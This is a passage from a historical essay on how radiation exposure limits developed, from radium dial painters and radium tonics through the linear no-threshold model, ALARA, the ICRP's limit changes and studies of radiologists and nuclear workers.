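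Many of the sellers took the medicine they sold. Findley John, a doctor in the Midwest, swallowed or injected about 1,000 micrograms and gave his wife 200. Researchers later located 29 people he had treated. Five had developed bone cancer, and another had cancer in the air spaces behind the ear. The researchers found some of these patients because of their symptoms, so the rate among the hundreds he treated was probably lower.

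The most famous tonic was Radithor, distilled water with about 2 microcuries of radium in each bottle. William Bailey of East Orange, New Jersey, sold some 400,000 bottles between 1925 and 1930, at a dollar each. Eben Byers, a Pittsburgh industrialist and sportsman, drank about 1,400 bottles over several years. His jaw decayed and he developed a brain abscess. He died in the spring of 1932, and *Time* ran a full page about him.

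Byers had the same disease as the Orange painters. The painters had been in the newspapers for years by then, but according to Lambert, his death did much to turn opinion against radium medicines, and Radithor disappeared. Other buyers probably found it easier to imagine themselves in a rich man's place than in the painters'.

### The limit of 1941

World War II brought orders for luminous aircraft and ship instruments, and the government needed to know how much radium workers could safely have in their bodies. Robley Evans, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had developed a reliable way to measure it. He added the radon a person breathed out to the radon that decayed inside the body, which he estimated from gamma rays. By 1940 he had reliable figures for 27 people.

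Of 27 people, seven carried 0.5 microcurie or less and had no symptoms. The other 20 carried between 1.2 and 23 microcuries, and all were ill. A committee of nine, including Evans, Failla, Martland and Flinn, set the tolerance level at 0.1 microcurie, a fifth of the highest amount carried without symptoms. Coursey reports that the members tested the number by asking whether they would be comfortable if their own wives and daughters carried that much. They left this reasoning out of the published handbook.

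The limit assumed a threshold below which radium did no harm, but seven healthy people were too few to establish one. If radium at their level had eventually given cancer to one person in ten, a group of seven would still have contained no cases nearly half the time. The committee also did not know about the cancers that radon causes when it collects in the sinuses and the air spaces behind the ear. None had been described in radium patients before 1952.

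Even so, the limit was more cautious than it looked. Evans had measured most people decades after their exposure, when nearly all the radium had left their bodies. By the formula above, someone with 0.5 microcurie after twenty years had once absorbed more than 90 microcuries. The committee applied its limit to the amount in the body at any time, including the first day, which gave it a safety factor that Rowland puts at between 10 and 100. The committee also had measured radium burdens for 20 sick people, whereas Mutscheller, who proposed the first X-ray limit, had only the exposures of healthy staff.

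Later counts largely supported the committee. By the end of 1990 Argonne had identified 3,657 women who had worked in the dial industry, and 64 of them, or one in 57, had developed bone cancer. (Lambert's figure of 55 in nearly 3,000 comes from an earlier stage of the study.) Researchers had measured the radium in about half of the women, and 2.6 percent of that half had developed bone cancer, against 0.9 percent of the rest. The 2.6 percent figure probably overstates the risk, since researchers exhumed many bodies because they suspected cancer.

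The cancers appeared between 5 and 63 years after first exposure. None occurred in anyone who had absorbed less than the equivalent of 100 microcuries. If a fifth of the radium reached her blood, a painter who swallowed 2.5 microcuries a day would have absorbed that amount in 200 working days. At the higher estimate of the paint's strength, she would have needed 30 to 40 days.

Rowland stresses that most exposed people lived as long as their neighbors, and considers a threshold possible. Evans had gone further and proposed a "practical threshold", on the theory that at low doses a cancer would take longer than a lifetime to appear. Rowland's plot of delay against dose did not support that theory.

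No one who entered the industry after 1925 is known to have developed a radium cancer. The limit explains only part of this, since it came 15 years after most painters stopped shaping their brushes with their lips. Keeping the brush out of the mouth was a simple change that required no unit, instrument or threshold.

### Patients and customers

As early as 1899, the New York journalist John Dennis called for states to license X-ray operators and make injuring a patient a crime. But the profession's rules barely covered patients. Malone counts a single mention of them in the international advice of 1928. The 1959 recommendations devoted half a page out of 22 to medical exposures and exempted them from dose limits.

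There was a reasonable argument for the exemption. A worker gains nothing medically from a dose, but a patient may urgently need an X-ray that a fixed limit could prevent. This argument covers only examinations that help the patient, at doses no higher than necessary. As late as 1990, Britain's radiation protection board estimated that a fifth of X-ray examinations were clinically unhelpful, and that known methods could cut patients' total dose by nearly half.

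Malone's explanation is that radiologists controlled the ICRP. For 60 years their international congress approved its members, and he doubts that a commission could have been more exposed to an interest group. The lack of attention to patients fits this explanation, but it does not show that anyone deliberately set patients' interests aside. Radiologists also adopted better tube housings and narrower beams, mainly to protect themselves and other staff, and these reduced the dose to patients too.

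Outside hospitals, X-rays were often used without any professional judgment. In the 1940s and 1950s, nearly every shoe store had a pedoscope, a fluoroscope that showed children's feet inside new shoes. Some gave a dose of one roentgen a minute. The American limit for X-ray workers was then 0.1 R a day or lower, so a child's feet could receive a worker's daily limit in six seconds. The comparison is imperfect because the workers' limit applied to the whole body, but the child got no benefit from the exposure. Beauty shops removed hair with X-rays, and doctors did the same to children with ringworm, many of whom later developed cancer. No specific law prohibited any of these uses.

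### X-rays before birth

Rollins, the Boston dentist whose exposed guinea pig lost her fetus in 1901, had warned against X-raying pregnant women. Obstetricians continued to do it, often for pelvimetry, which checked whether the mother's pelvis was wide enough for the birth. In 1954 a study of 98 women who had been pregnant during the atomic bombings of Japan found children with abnormally small heads and intellectual disabilities, most often when the mothers had been closest to the blast. Doctors could still attribute this to very large doses.

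Alice Stewart, a British physician and epidemiologist, challenged that view in 1956. She and her colleagues studied about a third of the 1,416 children who had died of leukemia and other cancers in Britain between 1952 and 1955, and asked their mothers whether they had been X-rayed while pregnant. These mothers reported X-rays more often than expected. If Stewart was right, an ordinary diagnostic X-ray could kill a child years later without causing any visible defect at birth.

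Her critics' one serious objection was that a mother whose child has died may search her memory harder than other mothers do, which could produce the association even if X-rays were harmless. The epidemiologist Brian MacMahon addressed this in 1962 by studying 734,243 children born in the northeastern United States and taking the X-ray exposures from medical records, which a mother's memory could not affect. He found the same link. But in 1970 Seymour Jablon and Hiroo Kato reported no increase in childhood cancer among survivors exposed to the bombs in the womb, although Stewart's results implied there should have been one.

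The resistance also had reasons that were less scientific. Stewart was telling doctors that a routine procedure had killed some of their patients' children. Klos and Rentetzi, drawing on a biography of Stewart, write that the epidemiologist Richard Doll worked to discredit her and that his allies suggested she was senile. Doll's view evidently changed, as Lambert cites a 1989 estimate by him that X-rays in pregnancy had caused about 5 percent of childhood cancers, or some 75 cases a year in Britain and 300 in the United States.

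The ICRP issued specific recommendations for pregnant women and women of reproductive age in 1965. Klos and Rentetzi argue that ignorance cannot explain the delay. They attribute it to unresolved disputes over the data, institutional caution, and the difficulty of basing binding standards on uncertain surveys and genetic theory (chiefly Hermann Muller's finding that X-rays cause mutations in flies). They also cite political influences, including Doll's campaign and American support for the findings of Jablon and Kato.

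Their account fits the years after 1956 well, except that Jablon and Kato published five years after the ICRP's advice, so their study cannot have delayed it. The account fits the previous half-century less well, because animal experiments consistently showed harm to embryos and few people disputed them. The problem in those years seems to have been that nobody with authority over the rules was responsible for asking about pregnancy. A 1930 Berlin textbook for X-ray technicians, whom its author assumed to be women, mentioned no danger to fertility or pregnancy.

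### How long each group waited

In 1970, the ICRP published a report on protecting patients during X-ray diagnosis. The table shows how long each group waited after the first published evidence of harm, and includes the X-ray workers for comparison.

| Group | First evidence | First rule or advice | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray workers | Burns, 1896 | German printed rules, 1913 | 17 |
| X-ray workers | Burns, 1896 | International dose limit, 1934 | 38 |
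| Dial painters | Radium jaw, 1924 | Labor Department guidelines, 1929 | 5 |
| Dial painters | Radium jaw, 1924 | Limit on radium in the body, 1941 | 17 |
| Unborn children | Guinea pig experiment, 1901 | ICRP advice, 1965 | 64 |
| Unborn children | Stewart's study, 1956 | ICRP advice, 1965 | 9 |
| Patients | Burns, 1896 | ICRP report, 1970 | 74 |

The dial painters waited less time for an exposure limit than the radiologists had, so outsiders did not always come last. They had a distinctive disease, a lawyer and sympathetic newspapers, and by the 1930s physicists already knew how to measure radium and draft a limit. But the guidelines came too late for the women who had fallen ill in the 1920s, whose bodies supplied much of the evidence.

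The figure for patients overstates how long they waited for protection, since lawsuits and better equipment had reduced burns long before 1970. National law gives a cleaner comparison. Britain first issued regulations to protect people who worked with radiation in 1961, and to protect patients in 1988.

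## Late cancers and the end of the harmless dose, 1927 to 1977

In 1934 the international committee set its limit at 0.2 R a day, which it thought a healthy worker could tolerate indefinitely. By 1977 the same body, under a new name, assumed that every dose carried some risk and asked how much risk was acceptable. Experiments on fruit flies started this change. Some of the later evidence came from the deaths of doctors who had worked under the early rules.

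### Muller's flies

Hermann Muller, a geneticist at the University of Texas, used X-rays to find out what a gene was, not to study radiation safety. *Radiation protection biology then and now* (2019) describes a disagreement between Muller and his teacher, T. H. Morgan, who doubted that genes were material particles. Muller thought they were, and X-rays, which deposit energy in tiny separate bursts, gave him a way to hit them.

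Many mutations kill the fly that inherits them, so Muller needed a way to detect them from missing offspring. He irradiated male flies and bred them so that each treated X chromosome was passed down in a separate bottle. If the chromosome carried a new lethal mutation, no males survived in that bottle. In 1927 he reported that heavy doses had raised the mutation rate by about 15,000 percent.

Doll credits this work with showing that mutations rise roughly in proportion to dose, and other geneticists soon measured the relationship more carefully. In 1935 Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky and two physicists reported that it was a straight line with no sign of a threshold. They also found that a given dose caused as many mutations when delivered slowly as when delivered quickly. If the same was true of people, small daily doses would add up over a working life, and a month's holiday would not undo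 their effects.

The international committee's limit, adopted seven years after Muller's paper, did not account for mutations. The committee's leading members were physicists and radiologists, and its evidence concerned skin and blood. Doll writes that specialists accepted that mutations could occur at any dose, but thought that shielding the reproductive organs would keep the number negligible. Most believed, however, that a dose too small to damage tissue visibly was also too small to cause a tumor.

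Harrison Martland, the medical examiner who had found radium in the New Jersey dial painters, was an early exception. In 1931 he discussed a new hypothesis that cancer begins with a mutation in a single body cell. He saw that if this was true, there was probably no harmless dose, and he suggested that the small amounts of radioactivity normally present in the body might cause some cancers. He had reached the later argument three years before the first international exposure limit, but he had no way to test it.

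In his 1946 Nobel lecture, quoted by Klos and Rentetzi, Muller said there was "no escape from the conclusion that there is no threshold dose". His evidence came from mutations in flies, and the lowest doses were still hundreds of roentgens. Applying his conclusion to a technician receiving 0.1 R a day meant extrapolating from high doses to low ones, from flies to humans, and from mutations to cancer.

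### Counting leukemia among radiologists

Doctors began to suspect that radiation caused leukemia in 1911, when von Jagic and colleagues reported four cases among people with long exposure. In 1931 a French physician, Aubertin, wrote that he had seen myeloid leukemia in five radiologists and only one doctor who was not a radiologist over the same period. But as a specialist in blood diseases, he may have attracted such cases. A review the next year found only 14 acceptable cases among radiation workers in the whole literature.

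In 1944 H. C. March, an American physician, compared radiologists with other doctors by matching the membership list of the American Roentgen Ray Society against death notices in medical journals. Leukemia accounted for about eight of 173 radiologists' deaths with a known cause, or 4.57 percent, compared with 0.44 percent of more than 50,000 deaths among other doctors. At the other doctors' rate, fewer than one of the radiologists' deaths would have been from leukemia.

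March compared the share of deaths caused by leukemia, not death rates. A group with few deaths from other causes will have a larger share from leukemia even if its risk is ordinary, and colleagues may have looked harder for leukemia in a radiologist. Neither is likely to produce a tenfold difference. March also pointed out that some of the other doctors had used X-rays, which would make the true difference larger. He still wrote cautiously of a relationship "if" one existed, though experiments had already produced leukemia in irradiated animals.

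His count could not show whether the 1934 limit was safe, because most of these doctors had probably started work before it existed and nobody knew their doses. But it was the first sign from human data with a proper comparison group that the profession's precautions had not controlled a late cancer.

### The Manhattan Project

By then the United States was building an atomic bomb, and one wartime reactor held far more radioactivity than all the radium anyone had refined. The Manhattan Project adopted the existing American limits for workers, though its scientists could not be sure they were safe. Robert Stone, the radiologist in charge of health at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, called the clinical study of its staff "one vast experiment".

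The project measured people's exposure much better than hospitals did. According to ORNL, the national laboratory that grew out of the wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a section at Chicago designed instruments for workers to wear. The physicist Ernest Wollan and colleagues developed the film badge, from which a technician could work out a person's exposure. With the dental films of 1936, a hospital could tell only whether something was wrong. Another Oak Ridge physicist, P. R. Bell, invented a portable monitor that sounded an alarm above a set level.

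The project had no human cases to use in setting a limit for plutonium, a new metal that, like radium, lodges in bone. It started from the radium limit of 0.1 microgram, which was based on the dial painters and radium patients. Officials first allowed 5 micrograms of plutonium in the body because it is less radioactive than radium. They cut the limit to 1 microgram in 1945, after animal experiments suggested that plutonium did more damage than they had assumed.

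The measures failed where practitioners trusted their own skill. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, physicists tested plutonium cores by hand, bringing metal that reflects neutrons closer until a chain reaction almost started. Harry Daghlian dropped a brick onto a core in August 1945 and died within a month. Nine months later Louis Slotin, who knew exactly how Daghlian had died, was lowering a metal shell over the same core. He held the gap open with a screwdriver instead of the spacers meant for this. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. Los Alamos then stopped the hand tests and had physicists work by remote control.

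### From tolerance to permission

After the war Taylor revived the American committee, with more members from the atomic program. By 1948 it had agreed to cut the whole-body limit from 0.1 R a day to 0.3 R a week, and it replaced the term "tolerance dose" with "permissible dose". The old term implied that the body could cope completely with the exposure, while the new one meant a dose that experts, given what they knew, did not expect to cause appreciable injury during a person's lifetime. The committee did not publish the new limit in its own handbook until 1954.

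In September 1949, experts from the United States, Britain and Canada met at Chalk River, Canada's nuclear laboratory. The Americans measured exposure in the open air, and the British measured it at the surface of the body, which scatters some radiation back toward the instrument. Later international advice treated 0.3 R a week in air as equal to 0.5 R at the surface, so each country could keep its method. The experts also based common limits for radioactive material inside the body on a "standard man" with agreed organ weights and rates of breathing and drinking.

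The international committee met in London in July 1950, for the first time since 1937, and became the International Commission on Radiological Protection. The National Bureau of Standards' *Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1951) gives the commission's reasons for lowering the exposure limit. The commission thought the old limit, which it stated as 1 R a week, was "very close to the probable threshold for adverse effects". Workers were also exposed to more penetrating radiation than before. The commission therefore adopted the limit of 0.3 R a week, measured in air, and allowed 1.5 R a week for the hands.

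In 1950 the commission still referred to a probable threshold, but it listed leukemia, cancer, shorter life and genetic damage among the effects to consider. Because some of these were irreversible and cumulative, it recommended making every effort to reduce exposures "to the lowest possible level". This would have been unnecessary if the limit were below a true threshold. The recommendation was the origin of ALARA, the later rule that exposures should be as low as reasonably achievable.

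Some older habits survived, including the 1928 advice to give unskilled radium work to temporary staff. Geneticists still had little say. In February 1951 Taylor wrote to the commission's secretary that a committee on external doses leaned a little too far toward genetics, and suggested adding two radiologists to balance it. At a conference in Stockholm in 1952, the British members proposed limiting the average dose to a population's reproductive organs to 3 R over 30 years. They estimated that this dose might raise the natural mutation rate by 10 percent, and thought the limit achievable without serious expense. Sievert objected that Swedish buildings contained concrete made with radioactive shale, and preferred 5 R. As with Mutscheller's figure in 1924, judgments of what was safe depended partly on what was practical.

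Muller also held back. He later admitted that the limit he proposed in these years was too high. He had feared that radiation users would reject a stricter one and go on ignoring genetic damage.

### Fallout

On March 1, 1954, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb about a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Fallout, or radioactive dust, landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat. One of the boat's crew died that September. Traces of fallout spread around the world, and radiation protection, until then a matter for a few thousand specialists and their staff, became a concern for the general public.

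The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, maintained that fallout added too little radiation to harm people. Muller and other geneticists disagreed, and in 1955 the commission kept Muller's paper on mutations off the program of a United Nations conference in Geneva. Much of the dispute depended on whether to count one person's risk or everyone's. If fallout gave each of a billion people 0.1 mSv, about a twenty-fourth of a year's natural background, the ICRP's present estimate of cancer risk would imply an added risk of less than 1 in 180,000 for each person, but 5,500 expected cancers in total. If radiation caused cancer only above some threshold higher than 0.1 mSv, the expected number would be zero. The ICRP now advises against predicting deaths from tiny doses this way because the uncertainty is so large.

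The American National Academy of Sciences and Britain's Medical Research Council each set up a committee to review the evidence, and both reported in June 1956. They agreed that genetic effects rise in proportion to dose with no threshold. The American geneticists recommended that nobody's reproductive organs receive more than 50 R before the age of 30. For someone who began work at about 20, this came to 5 R a year.

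The ICRP adopted an average of 5 a year for workers, in a unit called the rem, which for X-rays is about the same as a roentgen and equals 10 mSv. It expressed the limit as a formula for the total dose allowed by age *N*:

*D* = 5 (*N* − 18) rem

A worker aged 30 could have accumulated up to 60 rem, or 600 mSv. The average of 50 mSv a year was a tenth of what the 1934 limit had allowed.

The risk of genetic damage drove this reduction, but the experts had probably overestimated it. The British committee estimated that 0.3 to 0.8 Gy (30 to 80 rad) would double the human mutation rate. After 40 years of research on the children of atomic-bomb survivors, Doll put the doubling dose at 4 Gy or more for slow exposure. Cancer, which most standard-setters had expected their limits to prevent, became the main concern.

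The evidence on cancer came from studies of large groups of people. By 1952 an American-funded commission in Japan had shown that leukemia was more common among atomic bomb survivors who had been near the explosions. In 1954 the commission was losing participants and its sponsors were considering closing it, but the fallout dispute made its results valuable. Under a new plan, it tracked deaths in a fixed group of survivors, eventually about 120,000 people. That study still supplies most of what researchers know about radiation and cancer. In Britain, Court Brown and Doll traced 14,000 patients who had received X-ray treatment for a spinal disease and found that leukemia increased with dose.

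In 1957 the American geneticist Edward Lewis compared leukemia in bomb survivors, the British spinal patients, children irradiated for enlarged thymus glands and American radiologists. He argued that a straight-line relation between dose and leukemia risk, with no threshold, fitted all four groups reasonably well. The radiologists were the only group exposed to small amounts over decades, but their doses were guesses. In 1960 some distinguished radiobiologists still disputed that cancer comes from mutations. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, so the main source of fallout diminished before the scientific argument ended.

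### Two models

The linear no-threshold model (LNT) states that the added risk of cancer *R* from a dose *D* is

*R*(*D*) = *aD*

where *a* is the added risk per sievert. The simplest threshold model adds a dose *T* below which nothing happens:

*R*(*D*) = 0 when *D* is at or below *T*

*R*(*D*) = *a*(*D* − *T*) when *D* is above *T*

Suppose a department that uses temporary radium workers has a job involving 100 mSv, which it can give to one person or divide equally among ten, and that *a* is 4 percent per sievert. Under LNT, one person would have an added risk of 0.4 percent, or ten people would have 0.04 percent each, so the expected number of cancers is the same. If there is a threshold at 50 mSv, the one worker's added risk is 0.2 percent and the ten have none. Rotating staff therefore reduces the expected number of cancers only if there is a threshold.

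The main argument for LNT was that if a single altered cell can grow into a tumor, a smaller dose produces fewer such cells but leaves each one as dangerous as before. But cells repair most damage, and a tumor usually needs several changes. These objections make it uncertain whether the line stays straight at low doses, but they do not prove that a threshold exists, since repair sometimes fails.

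Counting cancers could not settle the question. Suppose that 20 percent of people die of cancer anyway and that a dose of 1 sievert (Sv) adds 5 percentage points. To detect the difference with reasonable confidence, a study would need about 500 exposed and 500 unexposed people at 1 Sv, about 50,000 of each at 100 mSv, and about 5 million of each at 10 mSv. Each tenfold reduction in dose requires a hundred times as many people, and the two groups must also be alike in smoking and everything else that causes cancer.

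The choice at low doses was therefore partly a policy decision. Klos and Rentetzi date the ICRP's adoption of LNT to 1959, but the ICRP's advice that year mentioned the absence of a threshold only as the most cautious assumption. In 1966 the ICRP made that assumption a basis for its recommendations. Wall et al. (2006) describe LNT as a "robust working rule" rather than a proven law, and note that some critics say it overstates the danger of low doses while others say it understates it.

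### How radiologists died

Radiologists' own deaths are the most direct evidence on whether the early rules worked, but the first well-known comparison was wrong. In 1956 the American physician Shields Warren reported that radiologists lived 5.2 years less than doctors without known exposure to radiation. He had compared average ages at death, which would have been lower for radiologists even if radiation had harmed nobody, because radiology was a growing specialty with many young members and few old ones. By one calculation, the difference in age alone would have produced a gap of at least six years.

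Seltser and Sartwell avoided this mistake in 1965 by comparing death rates at the same ages. That line of research covered 6,500 American radiologists, all men, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists show no radiation related mortality risk*. They had higher death rates than other physicians, and the gap was wider in comparison with eye specialists and ear, nose and throat specialists, who probably used X-rays less. The excess deaths included some from causes other than cancer. A later analysis of the same group, summarized in *Potential biomarkers of chronic low-dose radiation exposure for nuclear medicine technologists*, found that leukemia and lymphoma were especially frequent among those who entered between 1920 and 1939.

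British researchers followed radiologists for longer. *Mortality of british radiologists* (2005), a lecture on this work, divides 2,698 men into those who started before 1921, in 1921–34, in 1935–54 and later. These dates roughly match changes in the exposure limits. By January 1997, 1,198 of the men had died, 228 of them from cancer, and the researchers had lost track of only 27.

*100 years of observation on British radiologists* (2001) found that cancer deaths among people who registered with a radiological society after 1920 were 4 percent above the number expected for doctors in general, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the risk rose with time. Among those who had registered more than 40 years earlier, cancer deaths were 41 percent above expectation, with a plausible range of 3 to 90 percent. The researchers attributed this excess to radiation received by men who had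 started between 1921 and 1954.

These men had worked under the British rules of 1921, and those who started later had worked under the first international limit. The precautions ended the acute injuries but did not prevent late cancers. Someone who checked the same radiologists after 20 years would probably have concluded that the rules had worked.

There was no increase in cancer deaths among men who registered after 1954, but the follow-up may have been too short to show one. The earliest of them had registered only 42 years before the study ended, and the excess in the earlier groups was clear only after 40 years. Radiologists had also smoked less than other doctors since 1951, which lowered their cancer deaths and could hide some effect of radiation. Among men who started after 1920, cancers not linked to smoking were more common than in doctors generally.

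The largest study, published in 2016, is described in *Radiologists Do Not Face Elevated Risk of Radiation-related Mortality* (2016), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Amy Berrington de González and colleagues at the National Cancer Institute compared 43,763 radiologists with 64,990 psychiatrists, all of whom had graduated from medical school between 1916 and 2006. The team chose psychiatrists because so many other doctors now work near X-ray beams. Among all the men, radiologists had a 6 percent lower death rate than psychiatrists and the same death rate from cancer.

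Male radiologists who graduated before 1940 had done worse than psychiatrists of their time. The figures come from MDedge's *Radiologists no longer have higher risk of cancer-related death*. A relative risk of 2 means twice the psychiatrists' death rate, and the last column shows the range of values compatible with the data.

| Cause of death, men who graduated before 1940 | Relative risk | Plausible range |
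|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 8.75 | 1.89 to 40.53 |
| Acute myeloid leukemia and related bone marrow disease | 4.68 | 0.91 to 24.18 |
| Non-Hodgkin lymphoma | 2.69 | 1.33 to 5.45 |
| Stroke and related disease | 1.49 | 1.11 to 2.01 |

The first two figures have wide ranges because they rest on few deaths, and the range for leukemia includes the possibility of no excess. Still, leukemia is the disease March had found, and two American studies agree that the early entrants suffered from it. The result for stroke is harder to interpret, because the British study found no effect on deaths from causes other than cancer, even among the earliest radiologists. The researchers saw no sign of extra deaths from radiation among men who graduated later. They could say little about women, because only 208 of the 8,851 female radiologists had died.

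None of these studies measured doses. They show that radiologists' risks fell, but not how much of the fall came from exposure limits, better tubes, faster film or the habit of leaving the room. They also cannot show that present doses are harmless, because the increase in cancer that LNT predicts from a few millisieverts a year would be too small to detect. A study can also mislead by ending too soon. Jablon and Miller followed American men who had trained as X-ray technologists during the Second World War and found no increase in cancer, but they stopped in 1974, before most of the men had reached the ages when cancer is common.

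### One year at the first international limit

LNT makes it possible to estimate what the 1934 limit would have cost a worker who received all of it. Over 250 working days, 0.2 R a day comes to 50 R, very roughly 0.5 Sv. In its 2007 recommendations, which are still current, the ICRP put the added cancer risk for adults of working age at 4.1 percent per sievert. This figure counts cancers according to their severity, so it is not quite a probability of death. The estimate is

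0.5 Sv × 4.1 percent per Sv ≈ 2 percent

One year at the limit would therefore give about one worker in 50 a serious cancer, and ten years would give about one in five.

This is an upper estimate because the conversion from roentgens to sieverts assumes that the organs inside the body received as much radiation as an instrument in the air. That is about right for penetrating gamma rays, and the ICRP assumed in 1950 that 0.3 R in air gave roughly 0.3 R to the bone marrow, 5 centimeters below the surface. But most hospital X-ray tubes in the 1930s ran at lower voltages and gave softer rays, which lose much of their energy in the skin and the tissue just under it. X-rays of 30,000 electron volts, typical of a diagnostic tube, weaken by a factor of *e*<sup>−0.38*x*</sup> in *x* centimeters of water, which absorbs them much as flesh does. At 5 centimeters, about 15 percent of the beam remains,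 plus some scattered rays. If every important organ lay at that depth, a year at the limit would carry a risk nearer 0.3 percent than 2 percent.

The deaths of the British radiologists also suggest that few men received the full amount in their organs. At 2 percent a year, 60 percent of them would have developed a radiation cancer after thirty years. But cancer caused about a fifth of all deaths in the British study, so a 41 percent excess in cancer deaths would add only about 8 percentage points. The coefficient could also be too low. The ICRP halved the risk seen in bomb survivors to allow for slow exposure, and without that halving the estimate for one year would be 4 percent.

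### Justification, optimization and limitation

If every dose carries a risk, a limit alone is not enough. A department could keep everyone just below it and still cause cancers that a cheap screen would have prevented. But "the lowest possible level" was not practical either, because another layer of lead is always possible. The ICRP recommended doses "as low as practicable" in 1959 and "as low as is readily achievable" in 1966, when it added that users should consider economic and social factors. In 1973 it replaced "readily" with "reasonably", which gave the rule its present name.

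In 1977 the ICRP organized its advice around these principles:

- **Justification:** nobody should introduce a practice that exposes people to radiation unless it does more good than harm.
- **Optimization:** users should keep all exposures as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account. This is ALARA.
- **Limitation:** no individual's dose should exceed the ICRP's limits, even if the practice benefits society as a whole.

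Each principle covers a weakness in the others. Optimization adds up everyone's dose, so it could accept high doses for a few workers, which the limit prevents. The limit applies whether or not a dose has any purpose, so a shoe-shop fluoroscope could have met it but would have failed the test of justification. The limits did not apply to patients, whose protection depended on justification and optimization.

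The ICRP described optimization as a calculation. Let *X* be the cost of protection, *S* the sum of the doses that everyone receives, and *v* the amount that society will pay to avoid one sievert. The best level of protection gives the lowest total of

*X* + *vS*

Suppose that *v* is $100,000. A first sheet of lead costs $10,000 and spares the staff a total of 0.5 Sv over its lifetime, worth $50,000, so the department should buy it. A second sheet costs the same but spares them only 0.05 Sv, worth $5,000, so the department should not buy it. Choosing *v* requires a judgment about the value of a life, and the people who pay for the lead may choose differently from the people who stand behind it.

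The yearly limit for workers stayed at 50 mSv, but the ICRP now justified it by comparing radiation work with industries that most people considered safe, where accidents killed no more than about one worker in 10,000 each year. It estimated the risk of fatal cancer at 1 percent per sievert, about a quarter of its present estimate. Where the limit was 50 mSv, workers received about 5 mSv a year on average, which gave a risk of one in 20,000. A worker who received 50 mSv every year would face a risk of one in 2,000, five times the benchmark. The comparison therefore depended on most workers staying far below the limit, which in turn depended on departments taking ALARA seriously.

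## Tighter limits and the American move against ALARA, 1977 to 2026

In 1974 the ICRP's secretary, David Sowby, noticed that comparing radiation work with safe industries gave exactly the worker limit the commission had already used for two decades, 50 mSv a year. The commission thought this limit adequate and perhaps stricter than necessary, but in 1990 it cut the limit to an average of 20 mSv a year. The United States never adopted the lower limit, and in 2026 its nuclear regulator proposed to drop ALARA, the rule meant to keep people well below the limit.

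### Routine releases

Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 made people more aware of radiation, but these accidents did not drive the change. The public worried mainly about normally operating reactors, which release small amounts of radioactive gas and water.

In November 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California, told a Senate subcommittee that federal guidelines allowed the public far too much radiation. If everyone received the permitted dose, they argued, thousands more Americans would get cancer every year. Nuclear plants released much less than the guidelines allowed, so this was not an estimate of harm already done. But officials now had to explain why the limit should stay so high.

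Lauriston Taylor, who still led the American protection council, defended the existing limits to Senator Edmund Muskie. The Atomic Energy Commission nevertheless proposed tighter standards for power plants in June 1971. Taylor later testified in favor of the new standards, but he worried about holding every source of radiation to the "lowest practicable" dose.

### New doses for the bomb survivors

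Physicists had reconstructed the doses of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors from each person's location and the design of the bombs, because nobody had measured them. Around 1980, researchers at Livermore found serious errors in these estimates. Damp air over Hiroshima had stopped most of the neutrons, which do more damage than the same dose of gamma rays, so the old estimates of the neutron dose there were much too high.

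If neutrons had caused fewer of the cancers in Hiroshima, gamma rays must have caused more, so gamma rays were more dangerous than the ICRP had assumed. But the new doses explained only part of the rise in the risk estimate. Survivors exposed as children were also reaching the ages at which cancer is common, and excess cancers among them were increasing as they aged.

In 1987 the ICRP acknowledged that the risk had gone up but left the worker limit unchanged. Britain's radiation protection board acted first, advising employers that year to keep workers' average doses below 15 mSv a year.

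In its 1990 recommendations, the ICRP put the risk of fatal cancer for workers at 4 percent per sievert, four times its 1977 figure. At that rate, a year's work at 50 mSv carried a risk of one in 500, 20 times the benchmark for a safe industry. Someone who received 50 mSv every year from age 18 to 65 would accumulate 2.35 Sv, with a risk of about 9 percent. At 20 mSv a year, the total would be 0.94 Sv and the risk just under 4 percent. The ICRP chose the new limit to keep a working lifetime's dose to about 1 Sv.

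| Yearly limit | ICRP, 1977 | ICRP, 1990 | United States since 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 50 mSv | 20 mSv averaged over five years, and never more than 50 in one year | 50 mSv |
| Members of the public | 5 mSv | 1 mSv | 1 mSv |

The ICRP had announced the lower public limit in 1985, early enough for the American regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to include it in its 1991 rules. The NRC declined to adopt the lower worker limit, citing its regulatory experience. NRC staff tried again after the ICRP confirmed its limits in 2007, but in 2012 the commissioners refused to let them prepare a case for a reduction. In 2016 the agency dropped the whole revision because it considered the existing rules adequate.

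### Studies of nuclear workers

The bomb survivors received their doses in an instant, while workers receive theirs over years. The best way to check whether the ICRP was right to halve its risk estimate for slow exposure is to study workers whose badges recorded their doses. One country's nuclear industry has too few workers for this, so researchers pool data from several countries.

In 2005, an early study of this kind by Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues combined data on more than 400,000 workers from 15 countries and found a higher risk than the survivors' data suggested. The result depended heavily on the Canadian data, and Canada's regulator later traced the excess there to incomplete dose records for early workers. Missing doses make radiation look more dangerous than it is, because cancers are attributed to less radiation than the workers received.

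The strongest recent evidence comes from INWORKS, a study of 309,932 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. In 2023, David Richardson and colleagues published in the *BMJ* its latest results on solid cancers, which are all cancers except those of the blood and lymph. In total, 103,553 of the workers had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers. The death rate from solid cancers rose by 52 percent per gray, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 27 to 77 percent.

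Few workers received close to a gray. A worker who accumulated 100 mGy would have a death rate from solid cancer about 5 percent higher. About 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers, so the dose would add roughly one percentage point to that risk. Among workers who stayed below 100 mGy, the estimated increase per gray was about twice as large, though less certain (45 to 180 percent). The researchers found no sign that slow exposure was less dangerous.

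Critics point out that the researchers did not know who smoked. If the most exposed workers also smoked more, tobacco could produce the same pattern. The result barely changed when the researchers excluded lung cancer, so smoking probably doesn't explain most of it, though smoking causes other cancers too. Early badges also measured some kinds of radiation poorly, but the estimate was higher among people hired later, when the measurements were better.

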